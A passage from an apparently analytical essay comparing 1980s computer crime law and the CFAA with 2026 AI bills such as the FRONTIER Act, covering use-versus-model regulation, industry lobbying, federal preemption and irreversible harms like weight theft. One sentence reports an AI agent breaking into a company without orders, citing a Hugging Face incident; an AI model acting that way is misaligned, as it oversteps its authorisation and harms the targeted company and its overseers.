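The 1980s differ from the present in several respects, although all three readings depend on the two periods being alike. The computer crime laws targeted people who broke into other people's machines and put no duty on Digital Equipment Corporation, whose manuals printed the standard passwords that the 414s used. A 1984 law in the style of the current AI bills would have regulated the manufacturer.

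Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this as a choice between regulating uses and regulating models. Supporters of rules on use want to leave developers free to experiment, while supporters of rules on models want to avoid burdening the people who use AI. The paper finds serious objections to both and notes that rules on use can be even more burdensome than rules on models. Rules on use have another defect when an agent breaks into a company without orders, because there may be no guilty user to punish, and the CFAA has this problem in the Hugging Face incident.

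The change of target also affects how much harm vague wording can do. Anyone with a computer could violate the CFAA, so a loose phrase put millions of people at risk of prosecution. FRONTIER's heaviest duties would apply to companies with billions of dollars and large legal departments, which can ask the regulator what a term means and challenge the answer in court. An overbroad AI law of this kind would probably waste money and delay products more than it would lead to prosecutions of ordinary people. It could still do damage, for example by entrenching the companies that can afford to comply.

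Those companies, unlike the 414s, can also influence the text of the law. Computer crime bills met skeptics but no organized opposition, because intruders had no group to lobby for them. By August 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation. OpenAI argued in its blueprint that only the federal government has the classified intelligence, secure computing and weapons expertise that good oversight needs. This is a fair point, and it also favors one federal regulator over many state ones. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was.

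When a company has an interest in a bill, the bill isn't necessarily wrong, but Congress can't take a shared text as a sign of agreement, as it more or less could with the CFAA in 1986.

Recent AI bills differ on whether federal law should override state law. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Bullock thought its June predecessor was the best federal framework anyone had proposed. But he thought it would override so much state law that it would do more harm than good as written. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would similarly take power from the states while giving the federal government the power to block models. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. In 1986, the Senate committee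 left most computer crime to the states without much argument, since no industry was asking it to do otherwise.

The last difference is that some AI harms would be irreversible. Mistakes in the 1984 Act were tolerable because a hospital can restore its billing records and legislators can amend a statute two years later. Extinction is the extreme case of an irreversible harm, but the theft of a model's weights is a more ordinary one. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and once someone steals them, the developer can never be sure of having recovered every copy. FRONTIER treats such a theft as a critical safety incident even if no further harm follows.

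When a harm would be irreversible, lawmakers can reasonably act on weaker evidence, but they still need some. Otherwise any imaginable catastrophe would justify any restriction. Laws can also be hard to reverse. Congress has never repealed the broad CFAA offense it created in 1996, and it did not pass even Aaron's Law. FRONTIER's emergency orders would lapse after 45 or 90 days unless an official could justify them again, a safeguard the CFAA lacks.
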